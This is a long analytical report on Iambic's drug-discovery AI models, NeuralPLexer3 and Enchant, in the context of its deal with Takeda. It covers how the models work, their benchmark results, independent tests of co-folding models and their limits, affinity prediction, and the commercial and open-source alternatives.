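xₛ = s·p + (1 − s)·(xₜ − t·p)/(1 − t).

The fraction (xₜ − t·p)/(1 − t) is the starting point that would have led to the current position if p were correct. The program draws a straight line from there to p and moves the atoms to their position on that line at time s, which covers (s − t)/(1 − t) of the remaining distance to p.

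Suppose the program takes four equal steps to move one atom along a line, starting at 0 Å. The network first predicts a final position of 12 Å, so the atom moves a quarter of the way, to 3 Å. The network then revises its prediction to 9 Å, and the atom moves a third of the remaining 6 Å, to 5 Å. If the next two predictions are both 10 Å, the atom moves half the remaining distance, to 7.5 Å, and then all the way to 10 Å. The early prediction of 12 Å did little harm because the atom had moved only a quarter of the way there before the network revised it.

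A program can follow a straight path accurately in a few large steps. NeuralPLexer3 uses 40, according to the main text of the 2024 paper, though the pseudocode has a default of 100. The developers also keep the paths from crossing unnecessarily. If a complex contains two identical protein chains, either chain in the random start could become either chain in the finished structure. The developers match the chains so that neighbours in the random start correspond, as far as possible, to neighbours in the measured structure.

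### Where physical knowledge enters

Qiao and colleagues call NeuralPLexer3 "physics-inspired", and it uses physics at several points, including to create the starting arrangement, x₀. The program places atoms at random, then runs 64 short rounds of a simple simulation in which spring-like forces pull bonded atoms together, gather the atoms of each amino acid and each chain, and keep the whole complex roughly round. This produces a loose, tangled ball with the right connections, so the network doesn't have to learn that bonded atoms belong near each other.

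The network also gets chemical knowledge from its input graph, which includes the order and orientation of bonds, and from its training data. About 2 percent of training examples come from a set of 12.7 million small-molecule shapes refined with quantum-mechanical calculations. From these, the network learns which shapes are stable for a small molecule. Another 30 percent are predicted structures of single proteins, and about two-thirds are measured structures deposited in the Protein Data Bank before September 2020.

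As a last safeguard after generation, the program subtracts at least 1,000 from the confidence score it uses for ranking if a ligand collides with something or has the wrong stereochemistry. This places flawed structures below every sound one, but a flawed structure can still rank first if all the candidates are flawed.

None of this calculates the forces between a drug and its target. The inputs leave out hydrogen bonds, for example, so the network has to infer them from its training structures. NeuralPLexer3 therefore has strong built-in guidance on what a molecule can look like, but it learns where a ligand binds mainly from past examples.

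Training took 24 days on 64 Nvidia H100 chips, 16 times as many chip-days as the original needed, and the chips were much faster. The finished model predicts a complex in about 30 seconds on a single cheaper chip, while AlphaFold 3, DeepMind's own co-folding model, needed about six minutes on a different chip. At those speeds, 100 chips could process a million compounds in three and a half days, while AlphaFold 3 would take about six weeks, according to the developers' figures.

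### NeuralPLexer3's scores in 2024

The developers' main test used 308 complexes from the PoseBusters benchmark. They took the scores for AlphaFold 3 and the docking programs from the AlphaFold 3 paper.

| Method | Information about the protein | Within 2 Å | Within 2 Å and physically valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuralPLexer3 | Sequence only | 80.2% | 77.9% |
| AlphaFold 3 | Sequence only | 80.5% | 73.1% |
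| Vina (docking) | Measured bound structure and pocket | 59.7% | – |
| GOLD (docking) | Measured bound structure and pocket | 58.1% | – |
| DiffDock (AI docking) | Measured bound structure | 38.0% | – |
| Vina (docking) | Predicted structure and pocket | 15.3% | – |

The two co-folding models, NeuralPLexer3 and AlphaFold 3, placed ligands about equally well, and both did much better than docking programs that had far more information. NeuralPLexer3's accurate poses were more often physically valid. The percentages correspond to about 247 accurate poses for NeuralPLexer3, of which seven failed the physical checks, and about 248 for AlphaFold 3, of which 23 failed.

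That is a difference of about 15 complexes out of 308, too few to settle which model is better. The 95 percent confidence interval for NeuralPLexer3's combined score runs from 72.3 to 81.4 percent, which includes AlphaFold 3's score. (The paper's text gives NeuralPLexer3's score as 78.4 percent, slightly higher than its table.) NeuralPLexer3 also had somewhat more recent training data, since the AlphaFold 3 version in the comparison was trained only on structures available by 2019.

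Vina's two scores show how much the protein's shape matters. The program placed 59.7 percent of ligands correctly when it used the measured bound structure, but its success rate fell by about three-quarters when it had to use a structure predicted without the ligand. Nobody has the measured bound structure at the start of a real project, so the lower score is closer to what a chemist could have expected from docking into that kind of predicted structure.

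NeuralPLexer3's predictions were more accurate when its confidence scores were higher. Among the half of predictions with the highest confidence, 96.7 percent were within 2 Å. The overall rate was 80.2 percent, so the rate for the other half was about 64 percent. A Takeda chemist could reasonably act on a confident prediction and ask for an experiment when confidence is low, at least for complexes similar to those in the benchmark.

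NeuralPLexer3 was less accurate on unfamiliar complexes. Its developers built a second test, NPBench, from newer structures, including 572 cases in which either the pocket or the ligand differed substantially from the training data. The model placed the ligand within 2 Å in 60.7 percent of these cases. The developers took this as a sign that it generalizes well, and the result is respectable for a prediction from sequence alone. But the model failed in 39 percent of cases, twice the rate on PoseBusters, and drug companies often work on such unfamiliar targets and molecules.

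A third test, ConfBench, measured whether a predicted protein was closer to the correct state, bound or unbound, than to the other one. NeuralPLexer3 succeeded for about 70 percent of bound structures and 67 percent of unbound ones. On a subset of 54 unbound structures, it succeeded for 51.9 percent, compared with 29.6 percent for a version of AlphaFold2. Picking one of the two states at random would succeed about half the time, so NeuralPLexer3 did no better than chance on this subset. The developers caution that ligand-free structures are scarce and that some of the "unbound" references may not be entirely free of ligands.

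All these scores come from the model's developers and date from 2024. *PoseX* (2025), an outside benchmark, tested the original NeuralPLexer, whose code is public. AlphaFold 3 is also no longer the strongest model for comparison, since Isomorphic Labs (2026) announced a more accurate successor the day after the Takeda deal.

### The Revolution Medicines agreement

Revolution Medicines gained access to NeuralPLexer before Takeda did, through a multiyear agreement that Iambic (2025) announced in July 2025. The California company develops drugs against cancers driven by RAS proteins, the family that includes KRAS. It supplies protein structures and libraries of molecules from its own research, and Iambic uses them to train custom versions of NeuralPLexer. Revolution Medicines also gets access to PropANE, an Iambic model that predicts dozens of drug properties from a molecule's graph.

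On NPBench, the model was less accurate on pockets and ligands unlike those in its training data. A company that has spent years on one family of proteins may have many relevant structures that it never published, and training the model on them could make it more accurate for that family. Iambic has not published scores for the custom versions, so the size of any improvement is unknown.

Both companies can use the improved models. Each keeps exclusive rights to a limited number of targets and can name more to pursue alone. Revolution Medicines lets Iambic benefit from its private data, but the exclusive targets limit how far Iambic can use the models to compete with it.

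Iambic can receive up to $25 million in upfront and near-term milestone payments, and Revolution Medicines also reimburses research costs. The announcement mentions no royalties or payments for later clinical success. Iambic later called the agreement a "technology-enablement collaboration", which fits these terms because Revolution Medicines is mainly paying for better software and designs the drugs itself.

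The $25 million is the closest figure to a public price for NeuralPLexer, but it is a maximum and includes custom training and access to a second model. It is less than 1.5 percent of the $1.7 billion in headlines about the Takeda deal. However, Iambic could collect all of it within a few years without any drug reaching the market, and it is more than the $20 million from the share offering that Iambic has set aside for its AI platform. Takeda's technology-access payments could plausibly be similar in size, or larger if its contract also covers training on Takeda's own structures.

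## How well structure predictors do on unfamiliar proteins and molecules

A drugmaker mostly needs structures that nobody has measured. The compound may be new, or the protein may have a pocket unlike any in the Protein Data Bank, the archive developers use to train co-folding models. Outside tests from 2025 and 2026 suggest that these models are good at placing new compounds in a well-studied protein, but usually fail when a ligand binds in a way with no close match in the archive. None of the main tests included NeuralPLexer3. A few included the original NeuralPLexer, and the others provide only indirect evidence from similar models.

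### Sorting test cases by similarity

The most thorough test is Runs N' Poses, a benchmark that Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues (2026) describe in *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods*. It contains 2,600 complexes released after September 2021, the training cutoff for the four models they compared: AlphaFold 3, Chai-1, Boltz-1 and Protenix. For each complex, they found the closest match in the training data and calculated

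similarity = ligand overlap × pocket coverage.

Ligand overlap measures, from 0 to 1, how closely two ligands match in shape and chemical features in their bound poses. Pocket coverage is the percentage of amino acids around the test ligand that have a counterpart around the training ligand. The similarity score is the product of the two, so an overlap of 0.7 and a coverage of 80 percent give a score of 56. Two molecules with quite different chemical graphs can count as similar because overlap depends on their shape and chemical features.

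A prediction counted as correct if the ligand RMSD was under 2 Å and the distances between ligand and protein were also largely right. All four models did worse as similarity fell. In *Three Papers Demonstrating That Cofolding Still Has a Ways to Go*, the computational chemist Pat Walters describes the decline as almost linear, with success rates clearly below the usual 80 to 90 percent once similarity drops under 80. *Co-folding with a Soup of Representations* (2026) gives results for 90 ligands in the least familiar group, where similarity is below 20. AlphaFold 3 placed 26 of them correctly and Protenix 19. Of two newer open models, ESMFold2 placed 25 correctly and OpenDDE 14.

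These cases are not physically harder. When Škrinjar and colleagues used a conventional docking program to put ligands back into their measured protein structures, it did about equally well at every level of similarity. The co-folding models usually found the right pocket but struggled with unfamiliar poses inside it.

The researchers also tested a cruder method based on copying. They modelled each protein on its closest training example and laid the new ligand over the old one. For complexes similar to the training examples, this was almost as accurate as AlphaFold 3, although the researchers used the correct answer to choose which example to copy.

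More data of the same kind may not help much. Boltz-2, the successor to Boltz-1, had more than 25,000 additional archive entries to train on. These made more of the test cases familiar, but Boltz-2 was no better than Boltz-1 on the ones that were still unfamiliar.

Škrinjar and colleagues named NeuralPLexer3 as a co-folding model but did not test it. Their analysis suggests that its best-known score, 80.2 percent on PoseBusters, mostly reflects performance on familiar complexes, because 87 percent of the complexes in that benchmark have a similarity above 50 to structures released by September 2021. Iambic's researchers reported a more informative score of 60.7 percent for unfamiliar pockets or ligands, but it is not comparable with AlphaFold 3's 26 out of 90 because they defined unfamiliarity differently and did not require accurate distances between ligand and protein.

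### Altered binding sites

If a model has learned why ligands bind, its predictions should change when the binding site is destroyed. Masters, Mahmoud and Lill tested this on AlphaFold 3, Chai-1, Boltz-1 and RoseTTAFold All-Atom in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics* (2025). They started with CDK2, a protein that binds ATP, the cell's energy-carrying molecule, and altered the 11 amino acids that touch ATP.

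One version replaced all 11 binding-site residues with glycine, which has no side chain to hold the ligand. All four models left ATP in roughly the same place. Another version used phenylalanine, whose bulky rings should fill the pocket, but Chai-1 and RoseTTAFold All-Atom still put ATP entirely inside it. Several predictions had overlapping atoms.

The phenylalanine result is more damaging than the glycine result. In physics-based simulations, ATP stayed bound 61 percent of the time in the normal protein, 42 percent in the glycine version and never in the phenylalanine version, so predicting that ATP would stay bound in the glycine version was defensible.

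The researchers then made the same kinds of change to 285 complexes and ran AlphaFold 3 on them. With each kind of change, more than half of the ligands it had originally placed correctly stayed in the same position. Its confidence scores were high, so they were little help in detecting the problem. One likely reason the ligands stayed in place is that AlphaFold 3 looks up related protein sequences before it predicts a structure, and it finds almost the same sequences after a few amino acids are changed. NeuralPLexer3 also uses related sequences, so it could have the same weakness, but Masters and colleagues did not test any version of NeuralPLexer.

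Chemists wouldn't design a drug for a pocket filled with phenylalanine, so a model could fail this test and still be useful. Small changes to the ligand are closer to their everyday work. The researchers added methyl groups to glucose one at a time, and in simulations the sugar stayed bound 81 percent of the time after the first addition and 6 percent after the second. Chai-1 placed the sugar outside the binding site after the first addition, which was too early, while Boltz-1 still placed it near the original site after the last. Both models would have been poor guides to which version would stop binding.

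### Tests of the original NeuralPLexer

Morehead, Giri and colleagues (2025) included the original version of NeuralPLexer in *Assessing the potential of deep learning for protein–ligand docking*. On 41 complexes chosen to differ from one another, every deep-learning method was more accurate when the complex resembled older structures. This link was strongest for AlphaFold 3, Boltz-1 and Chai-1, and absent for a conventional docking program. The researchers also assembled 122 complexes with uncommon pockets, and AlphaFold 3 failed to find an accurate and physically valid pose for more than three-quarters of them.

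Many proteins have a main working site and, elsewhere, an allosteric site where a drug can change how the protein behaves. Allosteric sites interest chemists because they tend to differ more between related proteins, which makes it easier to design a selective drug. Eva Nittinger and colleagues at AstraZeneca found a more specific problem when they ran NeuralPLexer (presumably the original), RoseTTAFold All-Atom and Boltz-1 on 16 proteins with measured ligands in both kinds of site.

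According to Walters, the three models gave broadly similar results, often putting the allosteric ligand in the main site. Walters repeated the test with Boltz-1 and found that most allosteric ligands were more than 10 Å from their correct positions. These structures had been public since before 2021, so they were probably in the models' training data. The archive holds many more ligands in the main sites of these proteins, which may have outweighed the few allosteric examples. The problem persists in newer models. *Fine-Tuning DiffDock‑L for Allosteric Kinase Docking* reports a similar drop for AlphaFold 3 and Boltz-2.

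This is the best outside evidence of a weakness in NeuralPLexer itself, but the test used a model from 2022. Iambic has since changed the architecture and the training data, so Takeda would have to repeat the test on NeuralPLexer3 to learn whether the weakness remains.

### New compounds for a familiar protein

Predictions are much better when chemists already know a protein well. In *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes*, Kim, Correy and colleagues (2026) compared predictions with unpublished structures from their own project on Mac1, a coronavirus protein. Across the 489 measured complexes good enough for the comparison, AlphaFold 3 and Chai-1 placed about 70 percent of the ligands within 2 Å of their measured positions, Boltz-2 placed 53 percent, and a docking program placed 40 percent.

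AlphaFold 3 was about as accurate on ligands that differed chemically from earlier ones as on similar ones. This seems to contradict Runs N' Poses, but the two studies measure similarity differently. Up to 326 of the group's earlier Mac1 molecules were public before the training cutoffs, and most of the new compounds belonged to four structural groups. The models therefore had many examples of how ligands sit in this pocket, even if the new molecules had different parts attached.

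That situation is common in lead optimization, but Takeda's own projects may not benefit as much. The examples for Mac1 were in a public archive, whereas a drugmaker's structures for a new target are usually private. A model could learn from them only if Takeda supplied them as templates or paid for further training.

The models were poor at predicting how the protein itself moved. In 20 of the complexes a loop swung open by about 8 Å, and AlphaFold 3 missed all 20. It predicted 4 of the 19 cases in which the protein's backbone twisted. The ligands were often in the right place anyway, but a chemist looking for extra space to fill would have seen the wrong pocket.

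AlphaFold 3's confidence scores helped somewhat to distinguish correctly placed Mac1 ligands from misplaced ones. In a random pair with one of each, the correctly placed ligand scored higher about 76 percent of the time. Choosing among several poses for the same ligand is harder, and *Pyrite* (2026) found that confidence scores from Boltz-2, Protenix and ESMFold2 were barely better than chance at it. Such scores are therefore a poor basis for a Takeda chemist to choose between two plausible poses.

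### From pose to binding affinity

Even a perfect pose does not show how tightly a ligand binds. Affinity depends on a difference in energy between the complex and the separate protein and ligand in water:

ΔG = RT ln Kd.

ΔG is the binding free energy, R is the gas constant, T is the temperature, and Kd is the dissociation constant in moles per litre. A pose describes only the complex. When the ligand binds, it loses its contacts with water and much of its freedom to move, and the protein may need energy to open its pocket. These changes oppose binding and nearly cancel the effects that favour it, so a small error in either can greatly change the predicted Kd. At room temperature, an error of 1.4 kilocalories per mole changes it tenfold.

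Some models now predict affinity as well as structure. Kim and colleagues compared Boltz-2's predictions with measured potencies for 202 Mac1 compounds and found a correlation of 0.6, far better than docking. But the predictions were typically off by a factor of about 15, mostly because they overestimated potency. After the researchers corrected them using the measured values, the typical error fell to a factor of 3.5, compared with 4.8 for guessing the average potency for every compound. Boltz-2 was therefore useful for ranking these compounds but helped only a little in estimating each one's potency.

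They also checked whether the models could tell binders from non-binders among compounds that earlier docking projects had selected and laboratories had then tested. The table shows how often each method scored a randomly chosen binder above a randomly chosen non-binder, so 50 percent is chance.

| Target | Compounds tested | Binders | Docking | Boltz-2 affinity | AlphaFold 3 confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
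| Sigma-2 receptor | 506 | 201 | 78.8% | 83.8% | 56.1% |
| AmpC β-lactamase | 1,293 | 247 | 76.5% | 68.1% | 60.5% |
| Dopamine D4 receptor | 541 | 205 | about 71% | about 71% | 46.4% |

AlphaFold 3's confidence score was a poor proxy for binding affinity. Boltz-2 performed about as well as docking, which is about 10,000 times faster. The comparison somewhat favors docking, since most of these compounds had been selected by docking.

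High scores on affinity benchmarks can also be misleading. *MIRAGE* (2026) tested a predictor that ignores the ligand and returns the average affinity for the protein's family. Its correlation with measured affinities was 0.564, almost as high as the 0.588 for co-folding models. A family average is little help to a chemist choosing between two compounds for the same protein, because it is the same for both.

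The established alternative is free energy perturbation, in which a simulation gradually changes one ligand into another and calculates the effect on binding. *Ruby* (2026), which introduces a new affinity predictor, compares several methods on series of related compounds. The figures below are correlations with measured potency.

| Target | Compounds | FEP+ (commercial simulation) | Ruby | Nesso-1 (AI) | Boltz-2 | Molecular weight alone |
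|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p38 | 34 | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| PTP1B | 23 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| Thrombin | 11 | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| TYK2 | 16 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.06 |

On these four series, the two newer AI predictors did about as well as the simulations, while Boltz-2 usually did worse. For PTP1B, Boltz-2 was less accurate than assuming that heavier molecules bind more tightly. The series are small, though, and drug researchers have studied all four proteins for decades.

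Results were weaker on a less familiar protein, an enzyme from a virus that infects children. The data came from OpenBind, a British project that measures structures and affinities for AI developers and published its first dataset in June 2026. Rosetta Commons' *OpenBind releases initial structure and affinity dataset for structure-based machine learning* (2026) describes 699 compounds with structures, 601 of which also have affinities. Ruby's rank correlation on this set was only 0.574, though that was the highest of the methods Ruby's developers compared.

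NeuralPLexer3 produces structures and confidence scores, so Takeda's chemists would need a separate method to predict affinity. They can start a simulation from the predicted structure, but an incorrect pose would probably make the result inaccurate.

### Models Takeda could use instead

AlphaFold 3 is the obvious rival, but Takeda cannot use it for drug discovery under its public license, which *PoseX* lists as non-commercial. Some developers also leave it out of their comparisons, as *BioEmu2* (2026) did "for licensing reasons". Several other models are licensed for free commercial use. The results in the table come from different tests and cannot be compared across them.

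| Model | Terms | Result in an outside test or a rival's report |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 3 | Non-commercial | About 70% of Mac1 ligands; 29% of the least familiar ligands in Runs N' Poses |
| Chai-1 | Free, including commercial use (Apache 2.0) | About 70% of Mac1 ligands |
| Boltz-2 | Free, including commercial use (MIT) | 53% of Mac1 ligands |
| Protenix | Free, including commercial use (Apache 2.0) | 21% of the least familiar ligands in Runs N' Poses |
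| OpenFold3 | Free, including commercial use (Apache 2.0) | 76% on OpenBind after further training |

Chai-1's result on Mac1 suggests that a company loses little by doing without AlphaFold 3, at least for a familiar protein. The gap between AlphaFold 3 and its alternatives can be larger in other cases. *Practical Outcomes From CASP16 for Users in Need of Biomolecular Structure Prediction* reports that in CASP16, a blind test of structure predictors, AlphaFold 3 averaged 0.80 on a score for protein–ligand distances and Boltz-1 averaged 0.52.

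OpenFold3 may suit a large drugmaker best because the OpenFold Consortium, the academic and industry group behind it, has released both the model and its training data. A company can retrain the model on private structures without sharing them with a vendor. Takeda already has some experience of this because it is helping to train a shared model with other drugmakers.

The strongest systems of 2026 are probably proprietary. Isomorphic Labs has not released its successor to AlphaFold 3, and the drug discovery company Genesis has its own system, Pearl. Genesis' *Zero-shot Pearl System Surpasses All Cofolding Models on OpenBind* (2026) reports that Pearl produced an accurate, physically valid structure for 78 percent of 802 complexes of the viral enzyme, while no untuned rival exceeded 55 percent. With a stricter accuracy limit of 1 Å, Pearl reached 60 percent and Protenix, the next best, reached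 27 percent.

Those figures count a complex as solved if any of 25 poses is right, but a chemist could not know in advance which one that was. With a single pose, Pearl's success rate at 2 Å was 55 percent. Pearl also received a measured structure of the unbound protein, which may have helped. Still, a loop in this enzyme has to move about 4 Å before any of these ligands fit, and Pearl often predicted that movement.

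### Whether a proprietary model is worth paying for

Pearl's results are the best argument for paying. If the difference at 1 Å also appears on other proteins, chemists would much more often have a structure accurate enough to guide the placement of a single atom. But these results come from Genesis itself and are for a different product, and they do not show that NeuralPLexer3 has a similar advantage.

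Iambic can offer faster predictions. *PoseX* measured about three minutes per complex for Chai-1 and Boltz-1, while NeuralPLexer3's developers report about 30 seconds on different hardware. That difference would save half an hour of computing on a weekly batch of a dozen compounds, and roughly 170 days on one chip for 100,000 compounds. The value of the speed therefore depends on whether Takeda wants to screen large libraries.

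A vendor can also train a custom version, as Iambic does for Revolution Medicines. The OpenBind results suggest that such training matters a great deal, but they also weaken the case for a proprietary model. After further training on data for the viral enzyme, OpenFold3 reached 76 percent, close to the 78 percent that Pearl reached without it. Takeda could train OpenFold3 on its own structures if it had the staff and enough data for the target.

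Developers respond to criticism about memorization by arguing that most drug discovery concerns proteins and ligands that resemble known ones, where the models do well. Walters, who reports this argument, notes that many drug researchers think the opposite and believes the truth is somewhere in between. The Mac1 study supports the developers' argument in lead optimization, but not for new targets, where a drugmaker has the fewest structures of its own and would gain most from a prediction.

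In Runs N' Poses, 23 percent of predictions put ligand and protein atoms too close together and 16 percent had the wrong stereochemistry. Boltz-1x, a version of Boltz-1 that steers each structure towards plausible geometry as it forms, removed most of these errors, but it was no more accurate on unfamiliar complexes. A similar method in OpenBind's free model, which is built on OpenFold3, raised the share of poses that were both accurate and valid from 48 to 61 percent, according to Tamarind Bio's *Use OpenBind Online*. NeuralPLexer3's lead over AlphaFold 3 in physical validity is therefore worth less to Takeda, which can now get much of the same benefit from free models.

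Proprietary models also struggle with complexes unlike their training data. In *We Still Haven't Found What We're Looking For*, Walters finds this in developers' own results for Pearl and an early version of OpenFold3 on Runs N' Poses. Pearl's later result on the viral enzyme may reflect real progress, but it comes from one protein.

Free models are also improving quickly, which makes a multiyear license riskier. Tamarind Bio's *The Open Models that Outperform AlphaFold3* reports that OpenDDE correctly predicted 76 percent of antibody–target interfaces on one benchmark, versus 48 percent for AlphaFold 3. Tamarind sells access to such models, so it has an interest in the result. OpenDDE did well with antibodies but worst of the four models on the least familiar small molecules. Tamarind warns that many claims to match AlphaFold 3 have failed under independent testing.

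Nobody outside Iambic and its partners has published such a test of NeuralPLexer3. Takeda can run one itself on complexes its laboratories have measured but never released. It could sort them by similarity to the public archive, as Škrinjar and colleagues did, and compare NeuralPLexer3 with Chai-1 and a retrained OpenFold3. If NeuralPLexer3 were more accurate only on complexes similar to those in the archive, Takeda would be paying mainly for speed and convenience.

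## Enchant and Iambic's automated laboratory

Iambic's second model, Enchant, predicts properties that a pose does not show, such as how fast the liver breaks down a compound and how long the compound stays in the blood. In the joint programs with Takeda, Iambic combines Enchant with an automated laboratory that measures many of the same properties.

### How Enchant reads a molecule

Enchant is a multimodal transformer. A transformer, the kind of neural network behind chatbots, takes in a sequence of small units called tokens and learns how they relate to each other. "Multimodal" means the tokens can come from different kinds of data. *Scaling Multi-Modal and Multi-Task Transformers for Small Molecule Drug Discovery*, a conference abstract on Enchant's second version, lists molecular graphs, protein sequences, test measurements and free text. Public data vary in quality, so Iambic (2024)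 standardizes and cleans them before turning them into tokens.

For the imaginary bowel-disease pill, the model might take the pill's chemical graph and a description of a liver-enzyme test as input and predict the test's result.

Iambic first trains Enchant on all the data, then fine-tunes it for particular properties. It uses a parameter-efficient method that adjusts only a small set of parameters, so the fine-tuning takes little enough compute to repeat often.

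### Predicting human data from laboratory data

A drug program can test thousands of molecules in the laboratory but usually gives only one to people. Iambic calls this gap the "data wall". Its main example is half-life, the time it takes for the amount of a drug in the body to fall by half, which helps determine how often patients have to take it. In the simplest model,

half-life = 0.693 × V / CL.

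V is the volume of distribution, which is larger for drugs that spread widely into the tissues. CL is clearance, the volume of blood the body clears of the drug per hour. A drug with a V of 70 litres and a CL of 10 litres an hour has a half-life of about 4.9 hours, and halving the clearance would double the half-life.

Laboratory tests provide clues to both quantities. Liver cells in a dish show how fast enzymes break down a molecule, and other tests show how much of it sticks to proteins in the blood. A model can learn from many such measurements which chemical features matter, and then it needs human data mainly to learn how laboratory results relate to results in people. If people cleared each of five drugs twice as fast as the laboratory tests implied, the same correction might work for a sixth. Enchant may not use such a simple rule, but a few human examples can be enough for the same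 reason.

Iambic's *Enchant whitepaper* (2024) reports a test of Enchant on the Obach dataset, which contains human measurements for several hundred drugs. Researchers gave the model human data on just five molecules, then added preclinical data in the order a drug program usually collects it: test-tube results, mouse studies, and studies in other animals. The model's predictions for the remaining drugs improved as the preclinical data grew.

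They scored the predictions by Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings. It is 1 if the orders match exactly and about 0 if they are unrelated. For n drugs,

ρ = 1 − 6(d₁² + d₂² + … + d_n²) / [n(n² − 1)],

where each d is the difference between a drug's predicted and measured ranks. Here is an invented set of five drugs:

| Drug | Measured half-life (hours) | Predicted half-life (hours) | Measured rank | Predicted rank |
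|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 4 | 18 | 2 | 4 |
| C | 8 | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| D | 15 | 10 | 4 | 3 |
| E | 40 | 25 | 5 | 5 |

The squared differences add up to 6, so the correlation is 0.7, close to the 0.74 Enchant scored when trained on all the human data. The prediction for drug B is still badly wrong. A day after a dose, about 40 percent of the drug would remain in the body if its half-life were 18 hours, but less than 2 percent if it were four hours. A score of 0.74 is good enough to help choose between compounds, but not to set a dose.

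The previous best score was 0.58, according to Iambic, and models published since then have not matched Enchant's. *Towards Generalist Models for Molecular Property Prediction* (2026) gives 0.556 for MapLight, a specialist model, and *Closed-loop Auto Research for Molecular Property Prediction* (2026) raises a baseline of 0.519 to about 0.6. Enchant's lead looks substantial if all these groups split the data similarly.

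The half-life of a new Takeda compound may be harder to predict than those of the drugs in this test. Iambic describes the test molecules as "unseen", which probably means that Enchant was not trained on their human half-lives. Its training data may well have included laboratory or animal results for some of them, since established drugs are well studied. A newly designed compound has no such results until someone makes and tests it.

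### From the first version to Enchant v3

Iambic finished training the first version of Enchant in early 2024 and announced it that October. *Multi-Modal and Multi-Task Transformer for Small Molecule Drug Discovery* (Sirumalla, Farina and colleagues, 2024), presented at a workshop a few months before the announcement, seems to describe the same model. Version 2 followed in May 2025. Iambic rented extra computing power from the cloud company Lambda to develop version 3, which it released in September 2026.

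| Version | Announced | Size | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enchant v1 | October 2024 | Probably 1 billion parameters | Probably 2.25 trillion tokens, 15 kinds of data |
| Enchant v2 | May 2025 | More than ten times the scale of v1 | Not stated in the announcement |
| Enchant v3 | September 2026 | 41 billion parameters | 4.5 trillion tokens, 16 kinds of data, more than 6,000 molecular properties |

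The computing needed to train a transformer grows roughly with the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens. By that measure, version 3 took about 80 times as much computing as the workshop model. The number of data types has hardly increased. Robinson (2026) lists text, test results, molecular and protein structures, images, clinical trials and pharmacokinetics (how the body absorbs, distributes and removes a drug), among others, in *AbbVie and Iambic*.

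The 6,000 properties measure the model's breadth. Potency against 200 related proteins could count as 200 properties, and the model may predict some properties well and others poorly. Pharmaphorum reported that Iambic calls version 3 an "architectural leap", but news coverage of the launch gave its size and no accuracy scores.

Iambic also says that accuracy rises predictably with scale. For version 2, it showed this with a combined score across many tasks, which can hide a lack of progress on any one of them. Version 1 scored 0.74 on half-life with all the human data, and Iambic gave the same score when it announced version 2. Either Iambic repeated the old result, or a model more than ten times larger did no better on Enchant's best-known test.

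Takeda signed its agreement seven months before version 3 came out. Iambic presumably now uses the new version on Takeda's programs, as it will on AbbVie's.

### Results and baselines

Iambic's *Enchant v2* (2025) compares Enchant v2 with v1 and with TxGemma, a drug-discovery language model from Google DeepMind. The table includes the main results for both Enchant versions. Pearson correlation shows how closely predicted and measured values follow a straight line. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random high-clearance compound above a random low-clearance one, so 0.5 is equivalent to random guessing.

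| Test | Measure | Enchant | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human half-life, all human training data | Spearman | 0.74 (v1 and v2) | 0.58, best earlier model |
| Potency against kinases, a family of enzymes that includes many cancer targets | Median Pearson | 0.69 (v2) | 0.61 (v1); 0.55 (TxGemma) |
| Effect on breast cancer cells, without fine-tuning | Pearson | 0.45 (v2) | Lower for v1 and for fine-tuned TxGemma |
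| High or low clearance in rats, company post | AUC | 0.70 (v2) | 0.35, liver-cell test |
| High or low clearance in rats, conference abstract | AUC | 0.74 (v2) | 0.51, estimate from laboratory clearance |

Version 2 also did better than both rivals on public absorption and metabolism data from the drugmaker Biogen, and on Iambic's own measurements of permeability, solubility and inhibition of the cancer target CDK4.

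On a typical kinase, a straight-line fit to TxGemma's predictions accounts for 30 percent of the variation (the square of the Pearson correlation), compared with 48 percent for Enchant v2. That is a clear improvement, though about half of the variation remains unexplained. The breast cancer result is weaker, but Enchant had data on that measurement for only 12 molecules. A Takeda program that introduces a new test could therefore get some guidance from the model almost at once.

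This ability matters because pretraining does not always help when data are scarce. *KERMT*, a paper on another pretrained chemistry model, reports improvements for absorption, metabolism and toxicity measurements that have at least 2,000 data points, whereas a new program might have a few dozen.

TxGemma is fairly easy to beat. *Towards Generalist Models for Molecular Property Prediction* reports a correlation for half-life of 0.022 for TxGemma's smallest version and 0.556 for MapLight. Iambic used a larger version and fine-tuned it on the same data as Enchant, which should have helped, but a strong specialist model would have been a harder test. Sirumalla and colleagues did compare their earlier model with two widely used specialist methods, XGBoost and Chemprop, and reported that it did better on several tasks.

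The rat result is the most striking, because Iambic presents it as evidence that a prediction can be more accurate than an experiment. But the company chose a program where it had already noticed that laboratory clearance did not match clearance in living animals, so the laboratory test was bound to do badly. Enchant had also learned from a small set of rat results, which a liver-cell test does not use. The test's AUC of 0.35 is worse than guessing, and reversing its ranking would have given 0.65, not far below Enchant's 0.70. The abstract's figures differ, perhaps because the researchers used other compounds or another way of estimating clearance. The result is good evidence that Enchant can help when a standard test misleads, but it only weakly supports using Enchant to replace such tests in general.

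The abstract also reports that Enchant's uncertainty estimates are well calibrated. If it gives each of 100 compounds a 30 percent chance of being a hit, about 30 should be hits. Chemists can use such estimates to decide how many compounds to make.

### The lack of outside tests

All these scores come from Iambic, and nobody outside the company appears to have published a test of Enchant. At the launch, Connor Coley of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology praised what the model could do for drug developers but reported no independent results.

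The OpenADMET ExpansionRx challenge is a suitable test. More than 370 teams predicted 25,000 measurements on over 7,000 compounds without seeing the answers. Collaborative Drug Discovery's *Applying Real-World Drug Discovery Experience in the OpenADMET ExpansionRx Blind Challenge* (2026) describes entries near the top from the drugmakers Merck and EMD Serono. Their results suggest that a company of Takeda's size could build a competitive model for at least some of these properties. The startup Inductive Bio came first, according to Collaborative Drug Discovery's *Applying a Focused Modeling Strategy in the OpenADMET ExpansionRx Blind Challenge* (2026). Inductive Bio competed under a pseudonym, so Iambic could have entered without anyone knowing.

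Takeda will be able to judge Enchant in its own programs. Every week Iambic predicts the properties of new compounds and then measures them. If Iambic records its predictions before taking the measurements, a few months of work will provide a blind test of Enchant on the molecules Takeda cares about.

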